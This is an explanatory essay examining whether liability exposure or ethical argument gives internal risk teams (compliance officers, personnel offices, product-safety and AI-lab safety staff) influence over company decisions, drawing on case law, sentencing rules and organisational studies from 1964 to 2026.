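# Does legal liability or ethical argument give internal risk teams their power?

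## What it means for a risk team to win, and how liability could help it

Internal risk teams are the staff a company employs to find and limit the harm its own activities may do. They include compliance officers, internal auditors, bank risk managers, privacy officers and safety staff at AI laboratories. They rarely control the product or loan that worries them, so they have to persuade or frighten the people who do. People disagree about why they sometimes succeed. One explanation is that executives listen when ignoring a warning could cost the company dearly in court. Another is moral argument. Other possible explanations include reputation, pressure from regulators and the way the company is organised.

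Suppose a company is about to release an app that tells people which of their medicines are safe to take together. Its safety group finds that the app sometimes misses a dangerous combination in long conversations. The group estimates a 5 percent chance of a serious cluster of injuries in the first year, and thinks three more months of work would lower it to 3 percent. The delay would cost $40 million in sales, partly because a competitor plans to launch in the spring. The head of product wants to release the app on Monday with a warning label. The head of safety wants to wait, both because patients will get hurt and because their families will sue. The chief executive agrees to wait. Nobody in the room, perhaps not even the chief executive, could say with confidence which reason led to the decision.

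This is a *deployment dispute*, a disagreement inside a company over whether, when or in what form to release a product or keep it running. The safety group *wins* if the company takes the cautious course the group asked for, at some commercial cost, and would not have done so otherwise. The last condition follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something he would not otherwise do. If the app's servers would not have been ready before summer anyway, the safety group has not won. Wins can also be partial. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One described a team that wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a new generative AI product. The product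 managers kept that feature because they saw it as a selling point, but they took the team's stricter advice on other parts of the system.

### Why headcount is a poor measure of power

Evidence from AI companies suggests that a risk team's size and the seniority of its chief are poor measures of its power. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, safety and transparency of AI products. The early studies mostly found individual advocates improvising. Later ones found specialised engineers, designers and policy analysts, along with steering committees and formal reviews. Yet more than 120 of the studies, from 2019 through 2025, reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

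Formal procedure is no guarantee either. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a release process, told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major launch three months before release and being instructed, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Scholars of law and organisations use the term *symbolic compliance* for offices, policies and training that display respect for a law without changing what the company does.

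American prosecutors face the same problem when they decide how much credit to give a company under investigation for its compliance staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether the company has a "paper program". It tells them to compare the compliance staff's pay, rank and access to decision-makers with those of other departments, and to ask whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because of compliance concerns. That last question comes close to measuring wins, but it leaves out what the company would have done anyway.

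Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for AI laboratories in *Who Can Say No?*, between the ability to warn and the authority to stop. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They do not want teams to be scored by the number of stops, and they give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge. This is reasonable, because a team that gets its way early has little left to stop.

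### The kinds of liability exposure

*Liability exposure* is what a company or its officers could lose through lawsuits, fines, prosecution or court orders if harm occurs. Its kinds differ mainly in who starts the case and who pays.

If the medicine app injures people, the patients or their families can sue and collect damages from the company or its insurer. A regulator can fine the company even if no patient sues, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against it, for instance if it lied to a regulator about the defect. All of this money ultimately comes from shareholders who were not at the meeting.

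Officers can also be personally liable and face a fine, a ban from running companies or prison. Leniency toward the company does not remove that threat. The Justice Department's March 2026 enforcement policy rewards companies that report their own crimes, but it covers only companies, as A&O Shearman notes in *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. In a case described in Guidepost Solutions' *The DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the department gave the medical-device maker Balt credit for coming forward, while a grand jury indicted two individuals connected with the company.

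Shareholders can also sue the company for hiding the defect from investors, or sue its directors and officers on the company's behalf for failing in their *duty of oversight*. Under Delaware company law, this duty requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious legal risks.

### The arithmetic of caution

A company that cared only about money, and only about liability, would take the cautious course when

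Δp × q × D > C

Here Δp is how much caution reduces the chance of harm, q is the chance that the company is held liable if the harm occurs, D is the damages it would then pay, and C is the cost of caution. In the invented case, Δp is 2 percentage points and C is $40 million, while q and D depend on the law and the size of the harm.

| Damages (D) | Chance of being held liable (q) | Value of waiting (Δp × q × D) | Result when waiting costs $40 million |
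|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5% | $0.5 million | Release on Monday |
| $500 million | 60% | $6 million | Release on Monday |
| $5 billion | 5% | $5 million | Release on Monday |
| $5 billion | 60% | $60 million | Wait three months |

If damages are $500 million, the safety group loses at any value of q, because waiting would be worth only $10 million even if liability were certain. If damages are $5 billion, the group wins once q passes 40 percent. A legal reform that makes lawsuits twelve times as likely to succeed may therefore decide one dispute and have no effect on another.

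The rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank off a Manhattan pier in January 1944. The court had to consider whether a bargee should have been aboard. Judge Learned Hand (1947) proposed that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the injury, L. Hand's formula has no q because he was asking what a careful owner should do, and a careful owner does not discount the injury by the chance of escaping liability.

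If the medicine app's harm is $5 billion, the extra work costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected injury, so a court that followed Hand would call the Monday release negligent. A company that sees only a 5 percent chance of being held liable still gains by releasing then. If the harm is $500 million, the same work prevents only $10 million of expected injury, so the release is not negligent by Hand's test. A head of safety who still wants to wait then needs an *ethical argument*, a case for caution that rests on the harm being wrong, whatever it costs the company.

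Economists have long used these quantities to study law enforcement. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) analyzes the probability, size and form of sanctions and the rule of liability. The textbook remedy for a low q is a higher penalty, so if one offender in twenty pays, the penalty should be about twenty times the harm. This works only up to a point, because a company has no reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay (*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, 2026).

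The formula makes liability look weaker than it is because it holds q fixed. Under negligence law, a company that took care is also less likely to lose in court if harm comes anyway. Suppose the three months of work cut the chance of harm from 5 to 3 percent and the chance of being held liable from 60 to 20 percent. With damages of $500 million, expected liability falls from $15 million to $3 million. Waiting is then worth $12 million rather than $6 million, which is still not enough for the safety group to win.

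Companies do make such comparisons. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described one in November 2025, in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to internal documents, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. According to a document from November 2024, the legally riskier scam ads alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The same document reported that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulatory action, and another set out a plan to concentrate on countries where the company feared such action soon. This roughly fits the rule, which predicts little effort where q is low and more where it rises. Meta's comparison is cruder than the rule, though, because it sets fines against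 total revenue and ignores how much a given crackdown would change either. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents present a selective view and denied that the company acts only when forced.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The executive who makes a decision can have different incentives from the company. An expected loss of $6 million hardly matters to the chief executive of a large firm, but even a small chance of being personally indicted may worry the same executive a great deal. Personal incentives can also favor taking the risk, since a bonus may depend on Monday's release and the lawsuits may arrive after the executive has left.

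The safety group's memo can itself raise q. The families' lawyers would get it in *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that, under well-established product liability law, a company's own safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove that it knew of a hazard. If damages are $5 billion and the memo raises q from 5 to 60 percent, the value of waiting rises from $5 million to $60 million. This effect on liability can also tempt a company to keep its staff from studying or recording risks. Writing down the decision rule is hazardous too. In the Ford Pinto case, evidence that Ford had balanced lives and injuries against profits helped persuade a court that the company had consciously disregarded the danger.

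Legal language also gives standing to whoever uses it. Most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no authority over launches, but one of them said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". In this account, calling something a requirement settles the question without anyone calculating the expected cost of legal action, at least as long as the lawyer is willing to use the word. When there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and fairness would hurt the product, a manager in the same study saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

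### Rival explanations

Ethical conviction is the most obvious rival to liability, and it has some experimental support. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) studied how employees raise social issues with management. It found moral language more influential than economic language, although earlier work had found that employees believe economic language works best. In a summary from Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, David Mayer attributes the effect to anticipated guilt and says that moral appeals can do better when the speaker fits them to the company's own values. But the study looked at issues such as environmental protection, health care and poverty, and putting resources into a good cause is different from giving up $40 million in sales. The finding therefore makes ethical wins plausible but doesn't show that they are common. Stronger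 evidence would be wins over harms for which nobody could sue, fine or embarrass the company.

The effect of reputation is harder to separate from that of liability, because one scandal usually brings both into play. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics teams got more control than usual during public crises and elections. If reputation gave the teams their power, companies would be careful about harms that are lawful but look terrible, and less careful about systems the public never sees. The effect of a direct order from a regulator is easier to identify. Liability makes a choice more expensive, but an order removes it, so a company would change its behavior when the order arrives and only as far as the order requires.

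Staff who are hard to replace may win concessions by threatening to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A resignation shows that the threat is real, but it can have caused caution only if a change of course followed. Reporting lines may also give risk teams power, because a head of safety who can go straight to the board is harder to overrule than one who works for the head of product. Comparing companies that are under the same law but have different structures would test this.

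Competition mostly works against the risk team by raising C. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study, found that product managers often resisted ethics staff's advice when it was likely to delay a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of the leading AI laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Some of the risk team's apparent wins may therefore be due to a rival's delay.

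The reasons people give in meetings are weak evidence of what gives risk teams their power. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed deliberately presented ethical concerns as matters of product quality or regulation, because open moral argument invited conflict. Ethical conviction led them to speak up, but it wasn't what persuaded their listeners. Comparing how the same company handles the same harm before and after the law changes would give better evidence. If liability is the cause, caution should rise with the legal threat and fade if the threat passes.

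### A lopsided record

When the safety group wins, the app comes out three months late and some patients who would have died survive, but no newspaper reports it. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe this difficulty in their title, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. It weakens both the research on risk teams and the teams themselves, because staff who cannot show which harms they prevented struggle to keep their funding. Lost disputes, by contrast, come out through leaks, resignations and lawsuits, often with documents attached. Some defeats still stay hidden, however. Ahlawat and colleagues found staff who cut down their requests in advance because they expected a refusal, so no dispute ever took place.

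Lawsuits also skew the record because discovery opens a company's files only where somebody has a legal claim, so court documents over-represent the harms for which liability was possible. Interviews can cover other harms, but they depend on what staff remember and choose to tell. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The review identifies the leading AI laboratories as a setting that still needs study. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that far less is known about how developers decide to use a new system internally than about how they release one to the public.

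A collection of exposed defeats therefore cannot show how often a team succeeds. For example, Reuters reported that in the second half of 2024 a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of the company's advertising revenue from China. Late that year the company "asked" the team "to pause", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered it to disband. If the documents had stayed inside Meta, outsiders would not have known about the team's success or its reversal.

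## 1964 to the 1990s: personnel offices and product-safety offices grow out of legal risk

Personnel departments left a fuller record than most internal risk teams. US law requires larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workers to the government each year. Researchers can therefore see how the makeup of a company's workforce changed after it set up a personnel office, without relying on leaks or staff memories.

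Personnel offices grew after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII outlawed discrimination at work but did not define it or set out what evidence would prove it, as Carroll Seron (2018) notes in a review of *Working Law*, a 2016 book by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Most employers at first assumed that ending open discrimination would be enough. Because the law was unclear, personnel managers created their own compliance measures, starting with recruitment and training programs in the 1960s and adding formal hiring and promotion systems in the 1970s.

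Companies that sold to the federal government were under more direct pressure. According to *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), big military contractors created the first equal-opportunity posts after President Kennedy's affirmative action order of 1961. From 1971 a federal agency required contractors to write yearly plans with goals and timetables for the fair representation of women and minorities. The rules also call for a responsible official with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Contractors therefore acted largely because a regulator ordered them to, and only partly because they feared lawsuits.

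Other employers were under no such order, yet many changed how they treated complaints. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traces the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union staff at 52 organisations. Edelman argues that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. The pressure was greatest on organisations that were large, were close to the public sphere or already had a specialised personnel department. Concern for reputation therefore explains part of the growth, and so do the personnel departments, which helped create the procedures they later ran.

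### The inflated threat of wrongful discharge

Most private employees in the United States work *at will*, so their employer can fire them without a good reason. State courts have made exceptions to this rule, most of them in the 1980s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001). The most widespread exception forbids firings that violate a state's public policy, such as for refusing to break the law. Another covers *implied contracts*. If a company's handbook promises that people will keep their jobs as long as their work is satisfactory, an employee with a good record may be able to sue over being fired.

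Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared the real risk from implied-contract suits with what professionals told employers about it. They surveyed published court cases in six states and analyzed articles in personnel and law journals. According to Roehling and Wright (2003), in *Organizationally Sensible vs. Legal-Centric Approaches to Employment Decisions*, employees won 78 percent of the implied-contract cases described in those personnel journals. They won 15 percent of actual cases from the same period in California and Michigan, whose courts were very receptive to such claims.

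The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, put the median award in wrongful-discharge cases at $124,150. At the win rate reported in the journals, an executive would expect a case that went to court to cost about $97,000 in damages. At the win rate in the court record, the figure is about $19,000. A personnel manager who wanted to stop a firing had a stronger argument if the executive believed the journals, because the expected damages were five times as high.

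The court record is also biased, because companies settle many disputes and settlements produce no published opinion. Claims that reach a jury have already survived attempts to dismiss them, so employees can win most jury trials even if they lose most cases. The Mackinac Center repeated a figure that employees win about 70 percent of the time, which may be accurate for trials but still mislead an employer about the risk of firing someone. It also stressed average awards of $425,000 to $650,000, but a few enormous verdicts can pull an average far above the median.

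Some of the warnings were wrong. *New Developments in Wrongful Discharge*, an article for managers, listed breach of contract among several claims that "all carry unlimited compensatory and punitive damages". American courts do not ordinarily award punitive damages for breach of contract. The article also said that managers' own assets were at stake.

Exaggerating legal risk benefited the people who advised employers about it. The more dangerous the law looked, the more employers needed personnel staff to interpret it. An employment lawyer writing for SHRM, an association of personnel managers, recalls giving seminars on worst cases, "the workplace plane crash equivalent", without considering how likely those cases were. Roehling and Wright point out that a lawyer who approves a firing that ends in court may lose a client's trust, while clients rarely know enough to notice advice that is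 too cautious. They also cite a survey in which more than 85 percent of companies' outside lawyers thought they would personally benefit from a substantial rise in their clients' litigation. Managers had a reason to accept the advice, since deferring to a lawyer let them avoid blame if things went badly. Advisers could overstate the risk honestly, because big verdicts are easier to remember than dismissed claims. Internal risk teams can also gain influence without overstating the law, as bank risk officers later did.

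The threat was real, however. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) compares states by whether and when their courts adopted the exceptions, and finds that the implied-contract rule reduced state employment by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. Employers may have hired less because the rule was costly or because they overestimated its cost.

Fear of lawsuits did not necessarily make employers treat people better. Many responded by having employees sign a statement that the company could fire them at any time, with or without cause. This protects the company from implied-contract claims but leaves employees as exposed to unfair firing as before. It isn't a win for the risk team, because the company gives up almost nothing. Roehling and Wright add that it may increase total legal risk, since people who feel unfairly fired may sue for discrimination instead, which tends to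 cost the employer more.

They also describe a case in which legal caution undid a good outcome. An employee they call Heather reported a manager for sexual harassment, and the company found a stack of his emails that proved it. Everyone, including the harasser, accepted a settlement. He would be suspended without pay and receive counseling, and she would get a transfer and short-term financial support for counseling. The manager in charge then checked with a company lawyer, who thought Heather's request was more than reasonable but insisted that she first sign away all her legal claims. Heather was alarmed and hired her own lawyer, and the case headed toward litigation.

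### How courts came to accept companies' own procedures

Edelman developed a broader theory, *legal endogeneity*, of how such defensive measures acquire legal force. In this theory, the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law means.

The process starts with a vague statute. Personnel staff, lawyers, consultants and insurers tell employers what it requires and stress the danger of failing to comply. Employers respond with measures that outsiders can see, such as antidiscrimination policies, compliance officers, grievance procedures and training. According to Seron, the government devised such structures first, then contractors, universities and finally other private employers adopted them.

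Staff who run grievance procedures tend to treat discrimination complaints as cases of poor management or personality clashes. They look for a solution that gets the office working again and avoids a lawsuit. The procedures also make employees less likely to sue. Seron describes experiments in which people saw a company's diversity statement alongside data showing that it had failed to promote women and minorities, and still rated the company as fair. Lawyers often tell employees who consult them that they are unlikely to win against an employer with an established internal procedure.

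In a random sample of civil rights cases from 1969 to 2014, Edelman found that judges at first merely referred to an employer's policies, later considered whether the policies were relevant to the claim, and eventually deferred to them, taking the existence of a policy as evidence that it worked. Judges deferred whatever their political views. Frank Dobbin's review of *Working Law* explains how this could happen without any judge intending it. Judges define compliance only in response to the defenses that employers' lawyers present, and they repeatedly encountered the grievance-procedure defense. In 1998 the Supreme Court adopted a version of this defense in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*. In some harassment cases, an employer can now escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedure.

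Such a procedure lowers q, the chance that a court will hold the company liable, whether or not it reduces the harm. A company therefore has a reason to pay for an office even if it never intends to follow the office's advice. But an office that succeeds in protecting the company in court can lose power as a result, because, as Dobbin notes, experts have more trouble exaggerating the legal risk once workers are less likely to win.

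Judicial deference to these procedures would be sensible if they prevented discrimination. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that little evidence shows internal compliance structures reduce misconduct, although many branches of American law reward companies for having them. In *Working Law*, Edelman identifies three conditions that favor symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, intermediaries who interpret it, and the lack of a clear measure of results. Testing Edelman's pessimistic view therefore requires a way to measure results.

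### Effects on who became a manager

Kalev and colleagues combined the yearly federal reports of 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with interviews about when each workplace had adopted seven measures to increase diversity. Half the workplaces supplied at least 25 years of data. The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers could not produce the results. They also adjusted for changes in the workforce, the economy and the company's organisation.

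The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted a measure.

| Measure | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
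| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The measures that worked most broadly made particular people responsible for results. Plans named an officer and set goals, while committees brought together people from different departments who had to look for remedies and monitor progress. Training was far more common than committees or full-time staff, but it did little for white women or black men and was followed by a decline for black women. Even the best results were modest in absolute terms, with a committee raising black women's share of management from 1.4 to 1.8 percent on average.

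This is evidence against the view that all such offices are for show. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study of more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin again found that task forces and mentoring worked well, while "paper" policies often backfired.

Legal pressure also mattered, but mainly when an employer was sued or reviewed. After a workplace's first discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by 15 percent for white women, 4 percent for black women and 3 percent for black men. A federal compliance review raised the odds by 8 percent for white women and black men. Holding a government contract, which brought an employer under the affirmative action rules, did not raise the odds for any group. Only 32 percent of the contractors had ever faced a review.

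Diversity training also seems to have had different results under outside scrutiny. Among employers without federal contracts, it preceded a 9 percent fall in the odds for white women and an 11 percent fall for black women. Among contractors, the odds rose by 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. Kalev and colleagues suggest that legal requirements led contractors to put somebody in charge of compliance. If so, the law worked partly by changing the organisation, and the two explanations are compatible.

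Kalev and colleagues found no sign that these measures worked differently in the 1970s, the Reagan and first Bush years, or the decade after. If the measures had worked only because of the legal threat, they should have become less effective when federal enforcement weakened in the 1980s. But political periods are a crude measure of legal risk, and private lawsuits continued. Employees filed 24,174 employment discrimination cases in federal court in 1997, up from 8,993 in 1989.

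The study cannot fully establish cause, because employers choose their own measures and are not sued at random. A company might appoint diversity staff and promote more women because a new chief executive wanted both. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by looking for changes two and three years before adoption, and the results held. Their data also don't record who opposed a promotion or what argument persuaded them, so the study shows that an office can change results, but not that it did so by winning disputes over liability.

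### Product-safety offices and a vague warning

From the 1960s, American courts also increasingly held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody could prove carelessness. Here too, the alarm was greater than the change in the law. The 1977 article *Products Liability*, in the magazine *Regulation*, attributed the concern less to the legal changes than to sometimes exaggerated news of rising insurance rates and business failures. It accepted that some industries, such as ladder and machine-tool manufacturing, had suffered severely.

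In 1983 RAND, an American research institute, published *Designing Safer Products*, for which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product-safety officials at major manufacturers. They concluded that product liability was the strongest outside pressure on design decisions, ahead of regulation. The influence of reputation is harder to rank because it is difficult to separate from that of liability, since a lawsuit over a dangerous product also brings bad publicity. The officials also had an interest in stressing liability because, like personnel managers, they had more influence if their colleagues feared being sued.

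Eads and Reuter also found that lawsuits put pressure on designers to be careful without making clear how, or how careful to be. An engineer can check a drawing against a regulation that specifies the width of a gap or the temperature of a surface. But a jury judges a design after somebody has been hurt, often years after the engineers finished it, and another jury may reach the opposite verdict on the same product. If the company settles, its designers may never learn whether a court would have found the design defective.

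This weakens a safety office's case for any particular change. Suppose its staff want to add a guard to a power saw, which would raise the price by $10. They can say that injuries lead to lawsuits, but they may not be able to show that the guard would help the company win one. The head of product can reply that injured customers will sue either way. Vagueness can also help the office, because executives who cannot interpret the signal themselves need somebody to do it for them. The office's staff then have a part in the discussion, though they don't necessarily make the final decision.

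Later research casts doubt on how well the pressure worked. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998, reprinted by RAND) called the liability system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism" and argued that its effects differ greatly between industries. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) went further in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, arguing that its benefits often do not justify its costs, especially for widely sold products that regulators and customers already watch closely. This is compatible with what the safety officials told Eads and Reuter, since executives may worry about lawsuits more than anything else and still make few changes beyond those that regulation or the market would have forced on them anyway.

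Perceived liability was thus enough to make companies create personnel and product-safety offices and listen to their staff, but it did not ensure that the staff changed decisions. The personnel evidence suggests that this depended more on whether someone inside the company was responsible for results and whether someone outside checked them.

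## 1991 to 2026: compliance officers and internal auditors under the threat of prosecution

Compliance departments grew more out of a fear of prosecution than the personnel and product-safety offices before them, which grew largely out of a fear of lawsuits. In 1991 the United States began to offer convicted companies a smaller fine if they had run a serious program to prevent the crime, and companies could use published tables to work out how much such a program might save them.

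### What a compliance program is worth at sentencing

When Congress overhauled federal sentencing in 1984, a Senate report criticized small fines that white-collar offenders could write off as a business expense, according to Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the rules, first considered two ways of setting a company's fine. It could base the fine on the company's blame and ability to pay, or on the harm and the likelihood of detection, much like the economists' remedy of raising the penalty when few offenders pay. The rules that took effect in November 1991 base the fine on the seriousness of the offence and the company's blame, and they treat an effective compliance program as a reason to blame the company less.

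Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused recklessly, knowingly or intentionally, and a figure from a table of offence levels. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5. The score rises if senior staff were involved, if the company has offended before or if it obstructed justice, and falls if the company cooperated or had an effective compliance program. The final score determines the recommended minimum and maximum fines, which are multiples of the base fine.

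Suppose a company's salespeople overcharge customers by $20 million without any manager knowing, and this gain sets the base fine. The company cooperates fully and pleads guilty.

| Step | No effective program | Effective program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −2 | −2 |
| Compliance program | 0 | −3 |
| Final score | 3 | 0 |
| Multiples of the base fine | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
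| Recommended fine | $12 million to $24 million | $1 million to $4 million |

If this company is convicted, the program saves it between $11 million and $20 million. But if the company estimates a 2 percent chance of conviction in a given year, the expected saving for that year is at most $400,000, which would pay for only a few compliance officers. A larger program needs other benefits to justify it, such as preventing crimes or persuading prosecutors not to bring charges.

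The credit is also easy to lose. A company forfeits it by unreasonably delaying a report to the authorities, and usually also if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. A company can keep the credit despite an executive's involvement if its compliance staff can take a suspected crime directly to the board, its program caught the offence before outsiders did, it promptly reported the offence and no compliance officer was involved. The credit therefore gives companies a reason to grant compliance staff access to the board, but no reason to follow their advice about lawful risks.

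Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced by federal courts from fiscal 1992 through 2021 received the credit for an effective compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* reports that one of the 36 organisations sentenced under the fine rules in fiscal 2025 had an effective program.

This doesn't show that the incentive failed. About 90 percent of the organisations in the longer record had no program, and 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees. Large companies with compliance departments often settle with prosecutors and never reach sentencing. The commission suggests that lacking a program may contribute to prosecution, but its data cover only convicted organisations, and many law-abiding small businesses also have no program.

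The credit still exists in 2026. In April the commission approved the first inflation adjustment to the table of base fines since 2015, effective in November (*Inflationary Adjustment*, 2026). Prices had risen by 36 percent since 2014, according to the Federal Register's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026), so the old amounts had lost about a quarter of their value.

### What prosecutors, shareholders and investors can demand

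Prosecutors matter more than judges to most large companies because they decide whether to bring charges and what settlement to accept. Under the Justice Department's guidance on compliance programs, prosecutors should ask whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The department added the wording about resources and authority in 2020. Prosecutors should also find out whether the company refused requests for compliance resources, and why. Under the 2024 edition, they should compare the technology a company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it gives its compliance staff.

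A head of compliance can use these questions in a budget dispute, since an executive who refuses the money may have to explain the refusal to a prosecutor. The argument is weaker when nobody expects an investigation. Enforcement policy has also become more lenient. In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to use outside monitors more sparingly, and the March 2026 policy on companies that come forward followed.

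Shareholders can apply pressure through the duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid large sums to settle charges over payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing legal problems to their attention. He called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

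*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream, in which three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed past a motion to dismiss because, according to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no process that required managers to report food-safety problems to it. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, generally limited to their own area of responsibility. It later dismissed the claims against the company's directors, partly because they had responded to the problem.

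These decisions give risk staff a better chance of being heard. After *Marchand*, a food company's board would be unwise to go years without a report from its head of safety. But directors who hear a warning and make a good-faith decision to take a lawful business risk have not breached their duty of oversight. Insurance also often reduces the personal threat to directors. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The duty remains part of Delaware law in 2026, although amendments passed in 2025 limited which company records shareholders can demand before they sue.

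The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at companies including Enron and WorldCom, gave auditors more specific protection. At WorldCom, the chief financial officer had asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone an audit that was uncovering the fraud. Cooper continued the audit and took the findings to the board's *audit committee*, the directors who oversee the company's accounts.

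Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company must consist of independent directors, who hire and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must also have a channel for confidential complaints about accounting. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. These rules still apply in 2026. They give executives a personal reason to listen to internal auditors about the accounts, but they do little for a safety team worried about a product whose risks don't affect the accounts.

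### Hired to satisfy outsiders

Outside pressure created many compliance jobs without making colleagues respect the people who filled them. *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), an interview study of ethics and compliance officers by Linda Treviño and colleagues, found that most companies had hired these officers to help answer outside challenges, yet the officers struggled to establish their work as legitimate inside the company. The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), based on interviews with 70 general counsel and compliance officers at large American companies, suggests how outside pressure created these jobs. One general counsel said that some early compliance departments were part of a company's response to a major scandal. Other companies then copied them, until not having one became hard to explain.

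Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of Treviño's co-authors, described the officers' difficulties to Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*. The team had interviewed 40 officers. Business leaders tended to assume that they had little need for ethics staff because they "don't hire crooks". The officers also found it hard to prove which scandals they had prevented.

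To gain standing, some officers avoided the word "ethics", which they called the "e-word", and talked about business principles or integrity. Others counted the staff they had trained or the calls to the ethics hotline. These numbers gave executives something to look at, but more calls could mean either that employees trusted the hotline or that misconduct was rising. Treviño and colleagues also found that conditions at some companies, and not only the officers' tactics, made legitimacy easier to gain.

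*The Chief Compliance Officer* suggests that trust and access to everyday conversations are important to a compliance officer's influence. One compliance chief said that a chief executive would probably still listen to the general counsel first, even if the compliance chief reported to the board. Others said that colleagues kept them out of discussions because, unlike lawyers, they had no duty to keep what they heard confidential. An officer who learns about a product only when it is ready for launch has fewer ways to change it. *Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024) later found that colleagues saw compliance officers as a threat and that the officers felt threatened in return.

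Some practitioners think the profession lost influence when it began to focus more on the law. Carrie Penman began as an ethics officer at Westinghouse, running a values-based program, and is now chief risk and compliance officer at NAVEX, which sells compliance software. Penman accepts that scandals forced regulators to act, but recalls that early ethics officers reported to the chief executive, whereas many compliance officers now work beneath several layers of management. Penman wonders whether the narrower focus on legal compliance is partly to blame. Rules cannot cover every case, and staff who see compliance as box-ticking may look for loopholes. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights adds that a lawyer's goal of protecting the company can conflict with an ethics officer's goal of finding and fixing its problems.

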